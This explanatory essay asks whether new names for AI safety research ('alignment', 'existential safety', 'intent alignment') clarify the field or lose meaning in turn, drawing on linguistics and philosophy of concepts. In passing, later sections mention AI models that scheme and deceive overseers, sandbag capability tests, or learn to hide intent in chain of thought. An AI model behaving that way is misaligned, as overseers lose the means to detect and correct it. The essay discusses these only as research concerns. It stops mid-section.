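# Do new names clarify AI safety research, or lose their meaning in turn?

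## What the dispute is about

In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, explained why he told people he worked on "alignment" and not "AI safety". His post was titled *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities). He added in brackets that the word "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill", and that he might need a new word soon.

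A semantic treadmill is a cycle in which a term loses its intended meaning, people replace it, and the replacement loses its meaning too. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI have renamed their field several times, often after complaining that the old name had come to cover ordinary product work. They disagree about whether renaming helps. Some think any respected safety term will lose its meaning, so a new name only restarts the cycle. Others think precise words let people tell catastrophic-risk work from product safety, and that this is worth the trouble of changing names. Soares's aside doesn't fit neatly on either side, since he expected one word to lose its meaning and was ready to adopt another.

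### Two kinds of work, and some that is both

Catastrophic-risk work is research that aims to prevent mass death, loss of human control or human extinction from AI. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) surveys the scenarios in the literature and identifies the capabilities an AI system would need for them to happen. It separately considers propensity, meaning whether a system with those capabilities would use them to undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. This has not happened, so researchers have to reason from partial evidence about a future event.

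Product safety is work that makes a deployed AI system reliable, inoffensive and fit for its users. An engineer who trains a medical chatbot to stop inventing drug doses is doing product safety, and the work matters because a wrong dose can kill a patient. Research on loss of control concerns larger harms, usually from a different source. The chatbot does harm because it is not good enough at its job, while the AI takeover that researchers fear would come from a system that is very good at pursuing something its makers did not want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call these harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper from a large machine-learning conference.

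Some work belongs to both kinds, so anyone who uses a name to separate them has to decide where to put it. When a company trains a chatbot to refuse instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, it protects its product from scandal and may also hinder someone planning a mass killing. Much the same training teaches the model to refuse to write insults, so an observer could not tell the company's purpose from the method alone. Jha and colleagues give the example of filtering a model's training data, which may help against both takeover and social harms with little loss of the abilities users want. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objects more generally to the idea that existential safety work is separate from work on nearer applications.

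### Alignment, AI safety and existential safety

In its broadest sense, AI safety means "making sure that nothing bad happens" when someone trains or deploys a model, as *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* puts it. The essay limits itself to technical means of preventing large-scale harm, which is roughly what many catastrophic-risk researchers mean by the term when they don't explain it. Official documents tend to use the broad sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both research on building reliable systems and research on loss of control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report goes further and classes invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice with loss of control as "malfunctions".

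Existential safety is the reduction of risks from AI that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Permanent ruin includes a world where people survive but can never again decide their own affairs. Critch and Krueger (2020) used the term in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examined twenty-nine directions of current research for their possible benefit to existential safety. They warned that none of these was guaranteed to help if people deployed major results without enough forethought. The term therefore names a goal that a given technique may or may not serve.

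Alignment is the hardest of the three to pin down. In general it means getting an AI system's aims or behaviour to match a chosen target, but people dispute which target and which system. Jha and colleagues treat it as a relation with two blanks (what are we aligning, and to what?) and describe three common ways of filling them in:

- Under "task reliability", the system's behaviour should match what its developers intend, so a chatbot that follows instructions and does not make things up is aligned.
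- Under "social judiciousness", the system's effects in use should meet some outside moral standard. A recommender that wins clicks, just as its designers wished, and leaves its users addicted is a success for task reliability and a failure here.
- Under "takeover avoidance", the aims of a very powerful future system should not lead it to seize control.

A product team and a catastrophic-risk researcher can thus both report progress on alignment and mean quite different things.

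Some researchers deal with this by using a qualified term, an existing term with an added word that narrows it. The best known is intent alignment, which means that an AI system is trying to do what its operators want. As David Krueger points out in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), an AI can fail to do what people want simply because it does not know how, and in this narrow sense that is not a failure of alignment. Intent alignment would not remove every catastrophic risk, since a system could faithfully serve a group that is planning a coup. Some work on catastrophic risk also falls outside alignment. The October 2026 study of loss of control notes that people might still control an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures, though it adds that experts dispute whether such measures could be sufficient for highly capable systems.

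The field's names have followed roughly this sequence: "Friendly AI" from the early 2000s, "AI safety" from about 2015, "AI alignment" from about 2016, "existential safety" from 2020, the half-joking "AI notkilleveryoneism" from about 2022, and "AI security" from about 2025. They overlap, and most are still in use.

### The treadmill view

The strongest form of the treadmill view is a dilemma. If a name brings researchers grants, good students and the attention of ministers, people whose job is to make chatbots pleasant to use have reason to adopt it too, and they can, because nobody owns it. If it brings none of these things, it may keep its exact meaning, but it does little for the people who coined it. So a name cannot stay both precise and influential for long. Choosing a better word would not help, because the word is not the cause of the problem. Each change of name also makes things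 harder for newcomers, funders and anyone who searches the older literature.

Krueger gives an example in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026). A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

The view consists of four testable claims: (1) the term was once precise; (2) its prestige drew other people to it; (3) their use of it broadened its meaning; and (4) replacement terms lose their precision in the same way. Each claim needs its own evidence, and there is already reason to think some hold better than others.

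One question is how precise the word "alignment" was to begin with. Jha and colleagues trace its earliest uses in AI to work on highly advanced future systems, which fits the treadmill view. But Krueger recalls that before the word became mainstream, people already used it for a technical problem, the community working on that problem, and the larger aim of keeping AI from destroying humanity. Because the word already had several meanings, it had less precision to lose.

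AI alignment does have prestige. AAAI, one of the main academic AI conferences, gave it a special track at its 2026 meeting, as Language Log's *Alignment* noted. But prestige may not be what attracted people. Krueger has a simpler explanation, which is that AI researchers picked up the word because they suddenly had the problem it describes. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions, and researchers needed alignment techniques to make it usable by anyone.

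A term is broadened when it comes to cover more kinds of work or harm than it did, whoever is responsible. Capture is the accusation that companies or others broadened the term by applying it to work they would do anyway. A related accusation is safetywashing, which means presenting general capability gains or routine work as progress on safety. Grietzer (2024) writes in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* that many mainstream researchers count making models better at their tasks as alignment work, while people in the core AI-risk community reject this as safetywashed capabilities research. Krueger's account of "AI safety" would be a case of broadening without capture. He believes that people worried about extinction wanted their subject to look legitimate, so the term came to include such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

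The treadmill view depends most on the claim that replacement names lose their meaning too. Without it, the view is only the familiar complaint that words drift. This claim is also the most open to counterexamples. Even one name that became widely known and kept its meaning would count heavily against the strong version, though not if it kept its meaning because hardly anyone used it.

### The clarity view

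People who want more precise vocabulary can accept much of this. They argue that using one word in two senses leads to mistakes, some of them dangerous.

If alignment means task reliability, the engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing facts has plainly made progress in alignment. A researcher who fears takeover may be less pleased, since the change makes the system more competent, and a more competent system with bad aims might be better at deceiving the people who oversee it. Jha and colleagues do not say how large this effect is, but they propose measuring how often methods that reduce invented facts also increase the abilities a scheming system would need. They argue that nobody can even state this question while both sides of the trade-off are called alignment. Regulators face a similar difficulty, because one who orders an "alignment audit" to find out whether a system could copy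 itself might receive a test for demographic bias.

Vague terms may also reduce public support for the field. Casper quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who worries that if companies present extremely inoffensive chatbots as successes of alignment, people annoyed by those chatbots may turn against alignment as a whole. Krueger lists several confusions that come from the word "alignment", such as taking "this model seems aligned" to mean that someone has shown it is, and observes that all of them make the situation look better than it is. If he is right, even careful readers can't count on the errors to cancel out, because they all lean the same way.

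The view that new names clarify research rests on three claims: a new term separates the two kinds of work, the separation lasts long enough to be useful, and it changes what people do. The new term may be a new field name or, as Jha and colleagues recommend, only a term with a qualifier added.

The separation has at least anecdotal support. When Krueger helped to found the research side of the UK's AI Safety Institute, his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, described his own field as "AI safety" but not as "existential safety", a difference that the shorter name had hidden. An early reader of Critch and Krueger wrote in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) that distinguishing existential safety from safety in general made the risks easier to analyze. Neither example shows how people would classify the refusal training described above, which is the kind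 of case a new term would have to clarify to be useful.

How long a name needs to keep its meaning depends on its use. A grant programme might need a term to stay stable for three years, and a statute might need thirty. Both views can be right, because a name might lose its meaning within a decade, as the treadmill view predicts, and still have been worth adopting.

The most ambitious of the three claims is that a new term changes what people do. Researchers could use the word correctly and still carry on with the same projects. Soares clearly thought that labels can steer research, since in the same 2022 post he said the field should drop "AI safety" if the term led researchers to mistake a hard problem for a far easier one. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* applies this idea to the word "alignment". It proposes "aimability" for getting a system to do what its owner intends,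 good or bad, and "goalcraft" for working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. The fear is that aimability, the better-defined technical problem, will get nearly all the work while the two share a name.

Dated definitions, and counts of how papers and company documents use a term over the years, are evidence about whether the term was once precise, whether newcomers broadened it, whether its replacements fared better, and how long a separation lasted. Evidence about the newcomers' motives has to come from what they said and when they adopted the term. Experiments that show people the same work under different names, and comparisons of funding or research before and after a name change, help show whether a new term separates the two kinds of work and whether it changes what anyone does.

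## Why a respected name might lose its meaning

Soares's "semantic treadmill" echoes the "euphemism treadmill" that the cognitive scientist Pinker (1994) described in *The Game of the Name*, a newspaper article about style guides that ban offensive terms. People invent a polite word for something distasteful, the word picks up the distaste, and they have to find another. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", which had once meant any care of the body, and then to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". Pinker used the phrase again in his book *The Blank Slate* (2002). Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* lists Sharon Henderson Taylor's "euphemism cycle" of 1974 as a forerunner.

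The words for intellectual disability are an extreme example of this. Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as grades of intelligence, according to Cambridge University Press' *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020). An American association in the field had "idiotic and feebleminded" in its name because people then thought the words compassionate. Pacific Standard's *There’s a Name for How Our Language Evolves* says that the association dropped them by 1933, after they had become playground insults, and had changed its name twice more by 2007.

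### Souring and broadening

Pinker's explanation is that "concepts, not words, are in charge". A new name picks up the concept's existing associations without improving them. He concluded that names for minorities will stop changing once people treat minorities as equals. Serano (2014) independently reached much the same view about words for transgender people, and expected the replacements to stop only when the stigma does. The evidence for these views consists of examples, and Pinker chose words that people had replaced, so his list can't show how often a polite word survives.

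Even if Pinker is right about euphemisms, "AI safety" changes in a different way. Each new word for a toilet refers to the same room, but people replace the word once it sounds bad, because they look down on what it names. "AI safety" still sounds good, but the work it refers to changes, because people admire that work and want the name for their own. Pinker's treadmill stops when the stigma ends. People would stop stretching a safety term if the admiration ended, but that admiration is why they wanted to use the term.

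The analogy partly holds, because the field did choose a mild word for an awkward subject, as Pinker describes. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length from a 2020 podcast in which Andrew Critch said that people who cared about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Before 2018, he said, it was hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all. But the term did not then take on the unpleasant associations of its subject. Other people took it literally, and Critch kept hearing insiders say that the navigation of self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which is baffling, since those cars might crash. Soares made a similar complaint in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, writing that people often take "AI safety" to mean never running any risk, or building a machine that is safe because it is useless.

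The word "safety" has also become disreputable to some people. The researcher who disowned it in conversation with Krueger was avoiding a word that had taken on the bad reputation of its subject. A term can therefore become disreputable to some people while its meaning broadens for others, and a report that researchers have abandoned a name does not by itself show that either has happened.

Even where Pinker's treadmill occurs, it need not mean that renaming has failed. Language Hat's *McWhorter on the euphemism treadmill* quotes the linguist John McWhorter, who calls the treadmill inevitable and healthy, because opinion changes more slowly than words do and soon catches up with each new one. On that view, names need regular replacement, and people who object that a new one won't last misunderstand its purpose. That is some comfort to anyone who wants to rename a field, provided that replacing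 the name takes little effort.

### Broadening that nobody plans

Psychology provides a better match for what happens to safety terms. Haslam (2016) argued in *Concept Creep* that many of the discipline's concepts for harmful or painful things had come to cover much more, spreading horizontally to new kinds of harm and vertically to milder harm.

His example of bullying shows both. In the 1970s researchers used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. Its meaning then spread horizontally to include adults in workplaces, shunning and online messages. It spread vertically when people dropped the old requirements one at a time, so that bullying could be a single act, an unintended one, or one aimed at an equal or a superior.

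The word "bullying" came to cover milder behaviour, though nobody set out to change its meaning and no company stood to profit. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reviews the causes that Haslam had suggested for this kind of broadening, which include a growing sensitivity to suffering and a decline in violence. As the worst cases become rarer, people apply the old word to lesser ones. If "AI safety" has broadened in this way, from preventing extinction to preventing rude chatbots, it could have done so without anyone intending it.

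The theory has better evidence than the euphemism treadmill does. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, in which "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" became relatively more frequent. Some, but not all, of the concepts also broadened by a computational measure of meaning. "Addiction", for instance, appeared less in connection with drugs and more with behaviour such as gaming. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* points out that a concept could in theory narrow by excluding milder cases.

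In surveys, people who define bullying broadly also tend to define trauma and prejudice broadly, and Haslam and colleagues take this as a sign that sensitivity to harm lies behind all three. If so, a field that replaces one harm word with another should expect the new word to broaden too, because the same people will interpret it with the same sensitivity. That would apply to "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk", which are both harm words. Concept creep is a poor explanation for the broadening of "alignment", which is not a harm word, at least on its face, so something else must have contributed.

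Creep in a word's meaning also does some good. When people began to call severe neglect of a child "abuse", they recognised a harm they had previously ignored. But broader use may also make a word for grave harm seem trivial. This matters a great deal to researchers who want "safety" to refer only to preventing extinction, though somebody harmed by a faulty medical chatbot may reasonably consider the broader meaning an improvement.

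### Redefining a word that people admire

The accusation of capture requires someone who stands to gain. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how capture works in "Persuasive Definitions", a 1938 essay in *Mind* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). Some familiar words both describe something and carry a strong feeling. A persuasive definition changes what such a word describes but keeps the feeling, so that people transfer their approval to something new.

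CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* sets out Stevenson's example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One says that the friend lacks culture, having had little education and knowing few books. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has deeper culture than many educated people. Both use "culture" as praise, but the second speaker has changed what counts as culture. *Charles L. Stevenson* (2013) gives another example of this, a soldier who says that true courage is knowing when to run, and quotes Stevenson's remark that "words are prizes".

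An engineer at an AI company might likewise say that real safety means a product that people can rely on every day. The word keeps its favorable associations, which now extend to the engineer's ordinary work. This need not be cynical, since Stevenson allowed that people may use such definitions without noticing, and the engineer may sincerely believe that extinction is a distraction. So a list of companies that call their routine work "safety" isn't enough to tell cynical use from honest disagreement.

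CNRS objects that Stevenson accuses only the friend's defender of persuading, though the critic also uses a definition, the traditional one, to exclude the friend from an admired group. Similarly, a researcher who says that work on chatbots "isn't really alignment" is deciding who gets a respected name as much as the engineer is. The researcher's definition is older, which gives it some claim to respect but doesn't make it neutral.

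Vague terms can also help people who worry about catastrophe. A commenter on *An intervention to shape policy dialogue* considered a proposal to ask AI researchers about "accidents" instead of "risk". The commenter wrote that researchers might well agree that accidents matter while thinking of self-driving cars. Campaigners could then cite that agreement as support for a much more specific claim about future AGI, and retreat to the general idea of preventing accidents when challenged.

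People disagree about where the word "safety" gets its prestige. The forum post *Branding* argues for "AGI safety" over "AI alignment" partly because engineers, politicians and military leaders nod and smile at the word "safety", whereas people hearing "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means. But if those listeners were nodding at safety engineering, which had earned its reputation on other machines, then catastrophic-risk researchers borrowed the prestige of "safety" before anybody borrowed it from them. The complaint that others have captured the name fits "alignment" better, because few people outside the field applied that word to AI before the field made it known.

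In Stevenson's account, a persuasive definition usually makes a word more precise by choosing one meaning from the several it vaguely covers. The word as a whole broadens because several people do this and choose different meanings. CNRS notes that the old and new definitions of "culture" eventually appeared side by side in the dictionary. The three uses of "alignment" that Jha and colleagues distinguish seem to be a similar case. Each is fairly clear on its own, but confusion arises when a reader can't tell which one a writer means.

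### Covering more by saying less

Political scientists had a related problem after 1945, when they began to compare governments worldwide using terms made for Western ones. They tended to apply these terms to new cases and let the meanings blur. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called this conceptual stretching and complained that scholars were covering more "only by saying less", and less precisely.

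His argument rests on a distinction from logic. The extension of a word is the class of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. The more properties a word requires, the fewer things have them all. A writer can therefore broaden a term honestly by openly removing a property. "Civil service" makes sense only where there is a modern state. "Administration" requires less and applies more widely, and "staff" requires so little that it fits societies with no formal government. Each step up this ladder of abstraction gives the reader less information, but the term remains exact. Mair (2008) describes this as lightening a concept so that it can travel farther.

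Stretching happens when people apply a name to new cases without settling which properties it has lost. Suppose "AI safety" means preventing highly capable AI from causing human extinction. A funder who hears the term then knows how bad the harm would be and roughly what would cause it. If people openly drop both properties, "AI safety" becomes the prevention of harm from AI. That is a perfectly good general term, though the funder now knows only that someone hopes to prevent some harm. The term is stretched when a company reports a fall in insulting answers as progress in AI safety without saying that it has dropped those properties, and leaves readers to think of extinction.

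Sartori also proposed testing a term by asking what it does *not* cover. Political scientists of his time had built a theory of politics on the "group" without saying what would not count as one, so the concept applied to everything and explained very little. Some definitions of alignment would do badly on this test. If alignment is any research that makes the results of advanced AI good, most AI researchers can claim to do it, since few think their work makes the results bad. Outsiders would not have to broaden this definition, because it already excludes very little AI research.

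Sartori's rules suggest a remedy that a pure treadmill view leaves out. If a term broadens by losing properties, anyone can narrow it by adding one back, as "intent alignment" does, while "alignment" itself stays broad. But the rules assume that all members of a category share certain properties, and the work in a research field often doesn't. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, found Sartori's guidance helpful but observed that scholars who extend their ideas to new cases commonly need to adapt their categories. Some broadening comes from a subject's growth, as when researchers who had reasoned about imaginary systems became able to experiment on real ones.

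### How far would outsiders go?

None of these theories predicts how much a term will broaden, but an example with invented numbers can at least show what the amount depends on.

A label has 100 users, and 90 of them work on catastrophic risk. Call these 90 the genuine users, meaning only that they do the work the label was made for. Their work earned the label its reputation, so it is worth more to an outsider when they make up a larger share of the users. Let an outsider's gain be 10 times that share, and let the cost of adopting the label be 2, perhaps for rewriting a few web pages and putting up with some criticism. At the start the share is 90%, so the first outsider gains 9, pays 2 and comes out 7 ahead. Each arrival lowers the share a little, and outsiders stop joining when the gain has fallen to the cost:

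10 × share = 2, so share = 20%

Ninety people are 20% of 450, so 350 outsiders have joined by then. If the cost is 8 instead, joining stops when the share falls to 80%, at about 112 users, after only about 12 have joined. In general, joining stops when the share equals the cost divided by the multiplier (10 here).

A duller name would lower the multiplier. With a multiplier of 2.5 and the cost back at 2, joining again stops at 80%. But the genuine users would also lose most of the prestige. If they value the label as much as outsiders do before costs, the three cases compare as follows.

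| Kind of name | Multiplier | Cost to outsiders | Users when joining stops | Genuine share | Worth to a genuine user, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected, easy to adopt | 10 | 2 | 450 | 20% | 9, then 2 |
| Respected, hard to adopt | 10 | 8 | about 112 | 80% | 9, then 8 |
| Unglamorous, easy to adopt | 2.5 | 2 | about 112 | 80% | 2.25, then 2 |

In the last column, genuine users end up with 2 under either the respected name or the dull one if outsiders can adopt it easily, because outsiders keep joining until the benefit no longer exceeds the effort of joining. The respected name benefits genuine users more only until outsiders arrive. After that, the dull name is worth just as much and is far clearer. In this example, only making the respected name harder to adopt preserves both its clarity and most of its prestige.

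Suppose that the 90 genuine users get tired of this and move to a new label. The outsiders on the old label then have nobody's reputation to share, so they gain nothing from it and have good reason to follow. If changing the name leaves the multiplier and the cost as they were, the new label also ends up with 450 users, 20% of them genuine, and the treadmill continues.

Dilution of this kind can change a word's meaning because, as Pinker remarks, people learn a word by hearing others use it. If genuine users make up 20% of the people using the label, and everyone uses it equally often, a newcomer hears it four times from outsiders for every time from a genuine user. The newcomer would then be right to conclude from this evidence that the word mostly means product work.

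### When no treadmill runs

The example could fail to match real names in several ways, and in each case a name might keep its meaning or lose it harmlessly.

Nobody joins if the cost of joining exceeds the gain, which at the start means a cost above 9. The gain also has to be measured against the next best word. A company that can get the same credit for "reliability" or "trust" has little reason to take a term from another field and put up with that field's complaints. Pinker's condition is that names will stay put once the stigma has gone. The closest equivalent here would be for product safety to enjoy as much respect under its own name as it could get by borrowing one.

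In the example, outsiders also never change their work after adopting the label. Suppose one in four of them takes up catastrophic-risk work, perhaps because they now go to the same conferences. When 350 have joined, about 88 of them have become genuine users, which brings the total to roughly 178 out of 450, or 39%. That is still much less than the original 90%, but the number of people doing the work has almost doubled. Someone who cares about extinction probably won't count this as a loss, even though someone who cares about the word will. Whether outsiders convert at anything like this rate is an empirical question, and people who hold the treadmill view tend to assume that they don't.

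A broadened term also produces a treadmill only if its first users abandon it. They can instead keep it and add a qualifier when they need one, as Sartori's ladder would suggest. If they do leave, the treadmill continues only if the old name's reputation moves with them to the new one. Grantmakers and ministers who have never heard of the new name will not be impressed by it, so at first it will resemble the dull name in the table. It may stay precise for years for that reason alone, so a young term's precision does not prove that renaming works.

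In the example, all the prestige comes from the genuine users, so outsiders wear it out and eventually stop using the name. This is too optimistic if outsiders bring prestige of their own, as a company with a famous product does. The name may then keep attracting people however small the share of genuine users becomes, and the catastrophic-risk researchers would be a minority under a name whose reputation no longer depends on them.

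The example also gives the point where joining stops, but not whether reaching it takes two years or thirty. Most of the practical disagreement about renaming is about how long this takes.

### Watered down, or never mainstream

On the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, someone complained that "AI safety" often meant self-driving cars in practice. Dan H replied, in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, that anyone who wants a mainstream word for catastrophic risk must first make the idea of catastrophic risk mainstream. Until then, Dan H argued, the word will either be "watered down for some time" or fail to catch on, which is the dilemma behind the treadmill view. The commenter is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, since the Dan H profile links to the center's newsletters.

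This leaves some hope for renaming, though people sometimes treat it as proof that renaming is futile. "For some time" implies that a word might recover. The suggested route, like Pinker's, puts the concept before the word. If most people who build AI came to take extinction seriously, they would know what "catastrophic risk" meant, and a company that used it for rude chatbots would look foolish. Dan H was not much troubled by the association with cars, because work on them aimed at extreme reliability, a useful step toward safety in more capable systems.

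Krueger answered that "catastrophic risk" could also be watered down, until people applied it to events that kill dozens rather than millions or billions. In Haslam's terms, that would be vertical creep. Krueger thought "existential risk" could be diluted too, but was a safer choice. The exchange contains predictions that someone could check, but no data.

The dilemma assumes that anyone may use a word as they like. One solution is to have some body decide what the word covers. Psychiatry provides an imperfect test of this, since the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, sets the official American criteria for each diagnosis. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians had diagnosed the same people under successive editions. It found no general tendency for the criteria to loosen from 1980 to 2013, even though the meanings of "trauma"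 and "addiction" were broadening in academic writing over much of that period. The criteria for some diagnoses did become easier to meet, including those for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and earlier analyses of the criteria had pointed to more loosening overall.

Written criteria may restrain vertical creep, though nobody has shown that the manual's authority is what kept the old thresholds in place. They did much less to stop horizontal creep, because the committees that maintained those thresholds also kept adding disorders. An official definition of AI safety might likewise keep the criteria for each listed item strict while the list grew. The field's closest equivalent to the manual is legal definitions, which courts and regulators can enforce. Nobody has comparable authority over how a paper or an advertisement uses "alignment".

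The other solution is a costly claim, one that is expensive to make unless it is true. Any company can say "we work on alignment" without risking anything. A company that says it will delay a product if outside testers find that the model resists shutdown risks a real loss, and its rivals can't match the claim just by repeating the words. That loss corresponds to the cost of 8 in the example. But the cost has to fall mainly on the people whose claim is false. If genuine users also had to pay 8 for a label worth 8, they would gain nothing.

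The label might also be worth more to a large company, say 100 times the genuine share instead of 10 times, so the company would keep paying a cost of 8 until the share fell to 8%. A flat fee or a long certification form would therefore turn away students and small nonprofits well before it deterred the companies that critics accuse of capture. A promise to give up revenue when a test goes badly works better, because the company that would gain most from the label usually also has the most revenue at risk.

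## The case for more precise vocabulary, and the objections

Nobody can penalize a company for misusing the word "alignment". Jha and colleagues propose an easier remedy than enforcement, in which everyone keeps the word but each writer says what they want to align, and with what.

### Aligning what?

Jha and colleagues think researchers often disagree about what should be aligned, as well as about whose wishes or values an AI should follow. An engineer who works on task reliability looks at a model's behaviour on particular tasks, such as describing a photograph. Someone who works on social judiciousness considers a system in use, together with the people and institutions around it, so the same model might be aligned in one hospital and misaligned in another. A researcher who works on takeover avoidance cares about what a powerful future system would try to bring about, and today's models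 may give little sign of that.

Task reliability is also stricter than it sounds. The paper's definition counts a system as misaligned if its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible in any respect, so every wrong answer is a misalignment and almost any gain in ability is progress on alignment. Some researchers are content with this. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, count competence, meaning the knowledge and skills a model needs for its purpose, as one dimension of alignment. They also wanted a finer vocabulary, because they thought the usual aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty ignored context. But they used it to bring more work under the name "alignment", so a more precise vocabulary does not necessarily narrow the field.

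The three ideals give different verdicts on the same piece of work, such as a reduction in hallucinations, the facts that a model invents.

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what | Fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour on particular tasks | What the developers intend | Progress |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, with its surroundings | An outside moral standard | Usually progress, since less misinformation spreads |
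| Takeover avoidance | What a very powerful future system tries to bring about | Aims that do not lead to a takeover | Possibly a setback |

### Fewer invented facts

A model can become more truthful by learning more or by getting better at noticing when it is unsure. Suppose a model faces 1,000 medical questions in a hypothetical test. It gets 700 right, invents answers to 200 and admits ignorance on the other 100. One team gives it more medical training, after which it gets 850 right, invents 50 answers and admits ignorance on 100. Another team starts with the same original model and teaches it to notice when it is unsure, without adding medical knowledge. It still gets 700 right, but now invents only 50 answers and admits ignorance on 250. Both teams can report that they cut hallucinations by three quarters.

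Judged by task reliability, both teams made progress, and the first made more. Patients read less misinformation in either case, so a researcher who studies social harm would probably be pleased too. A researcher who fears takeover would ask what else changed. Jha and colleagues are concerned about situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A model with hidden aims could use this knowledge to deceive its overseers, or to "sandbag", meaning to do badly on purpose on tests for dangerous abilities. The first team made the model more knowledgeable in general, and the second made it a better judge of what it knows, which is a kind of self-knowledge even though it sounds harmless.

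Neither change necessarily made the model better at scheming, so Jha and colleagues want someone to measure the effect. They also ask whether models with more situational awareness are better able to sandbag. For now, the hallucination case is only a reason to look for a conflict between the ideals.

Jha and colleagues have better evidence for two other conflicts. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, its own tests showed that they invented facts more often than its earlier GPT-4.5, though they belonged to a line of models built to reason well about subjects like mathematics. They would call this a gain in positive alignment (doing what people want) and a loss in negative alignment (not doing what they don't want). "Do only what we want" and "do nothing we don't want" are logically the same instruction, but a developer can test the first on a fixed list of tasks, while nobody can list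 every unwanted act in advance.

The other conflict concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A company may train the model to keep offensive or alarming passages out of this text, and the training succeeds on those terms if the passages disappear. But OpenAI researchers reported in 2025, based on experiments, that such training can teach a model to hide its intent, which makes a scheming model harder to catch by reading its reasoning. The same intervention can therefore achieve task reliability while undermining takeover avoidance.

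Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal of alignment could cover all three. That seems too strong. Doctors pursue one thing called health even though its parts can conflict, as when a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure but damages the kidneys. But because the parts of alignment can also conflict, a report of "better alignment" is incomplete unless researchers specify which part improved, just as it would be incomplete to call that patient "healthier".

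### Qualifiers and reviewers

The paper's recommendations are mostly about how to write and review research. Researchers should state what they are aligning and how they measure success. Conferences should divide alignment into subareas when they invite submissions, and find reviewers for each. Researchers should also be open about differences of method, since some consider work on future systems necessary foresight and others consider it science fiction. Finally, they should explain to policymakers that "alignment" has several meanings.

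Another recommendation is to distinguish social goals from the properties of a model. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, is the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. Someone who wants to prevent it might give chatbots better access to facts, so that they flatter users less and can contradict those who are wrong. Someone else with the same goal might object that this lets a few companies overrule what millions of people believe. An engineer told only to "work on gradual disempowerment" therefore would not know what to change.

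Finally, Jha and colleagues ask for qualified terms. Researchers who fear an AI takeover cannot yet experiment on the systems they fear, so they study whether present models have something like preferences, and whether those preferences are good. If they called this work "preference alignment", a critic could say that language models have no preferences without also arguing about whether AI will ever take over.

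The proposal doesn't require a new name for the field, so much of the treadmill objection doesn't apply. Researchers can keep using "alignment", without having to transfer its reputation to a new word or get outsiders to adopt one. But qualifiers can also drift in meaning, and the best-known one already has.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks what it would mean for an AI to follow its developers' intent when developers give ambiguous instructions, contradict one another and want things they would regret. To settle all these cases as the developers would wish on reflection, an AI would have to know and follow their deeper values, so "intent alignment" would mean the same as "value alignment", the term it was supposed to differ from. Seth Herd, whose work the post discusses, replied that he was using the term more narrowly, for an AI that follows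 a person's short-term instructions as that person meant them. He admitted that he often left out the words "short-term", and said that the original definition was far broader.

Krueger adds another sense in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, where he describes intent alignment as the AI behaving as intended. By that definition, an AI that tries to help but fails through ignorance is not intent-aligned, though it is in the narrow sense he gives elsewhere in the essay. This is ordinary drift in a term's meaning among people who care about the distinction, and no company stood to gain from it.

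The best reply is that the qualifier made the disagreement easy to find. Herd and the post's author realized within one exchange that they meant different things, and went on to argue about the real problem of what such an AI should do if a disgruntled programmer hijacks the channel that carries its instructions. Two people who both said "alignment" might have taken much longer to reach that problem.

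### Why the errors might not cancel out

Krueger claims that the confusions over "alignment" all make things look better than they are. He is a professor who has long worked on AI safety, and he now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. He therefore has a cause to advance, but readers can still check each step of his argument.

If a company announces, "Our new model is aligned," a trusting reader could draw five conclusions, and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* objects to each.

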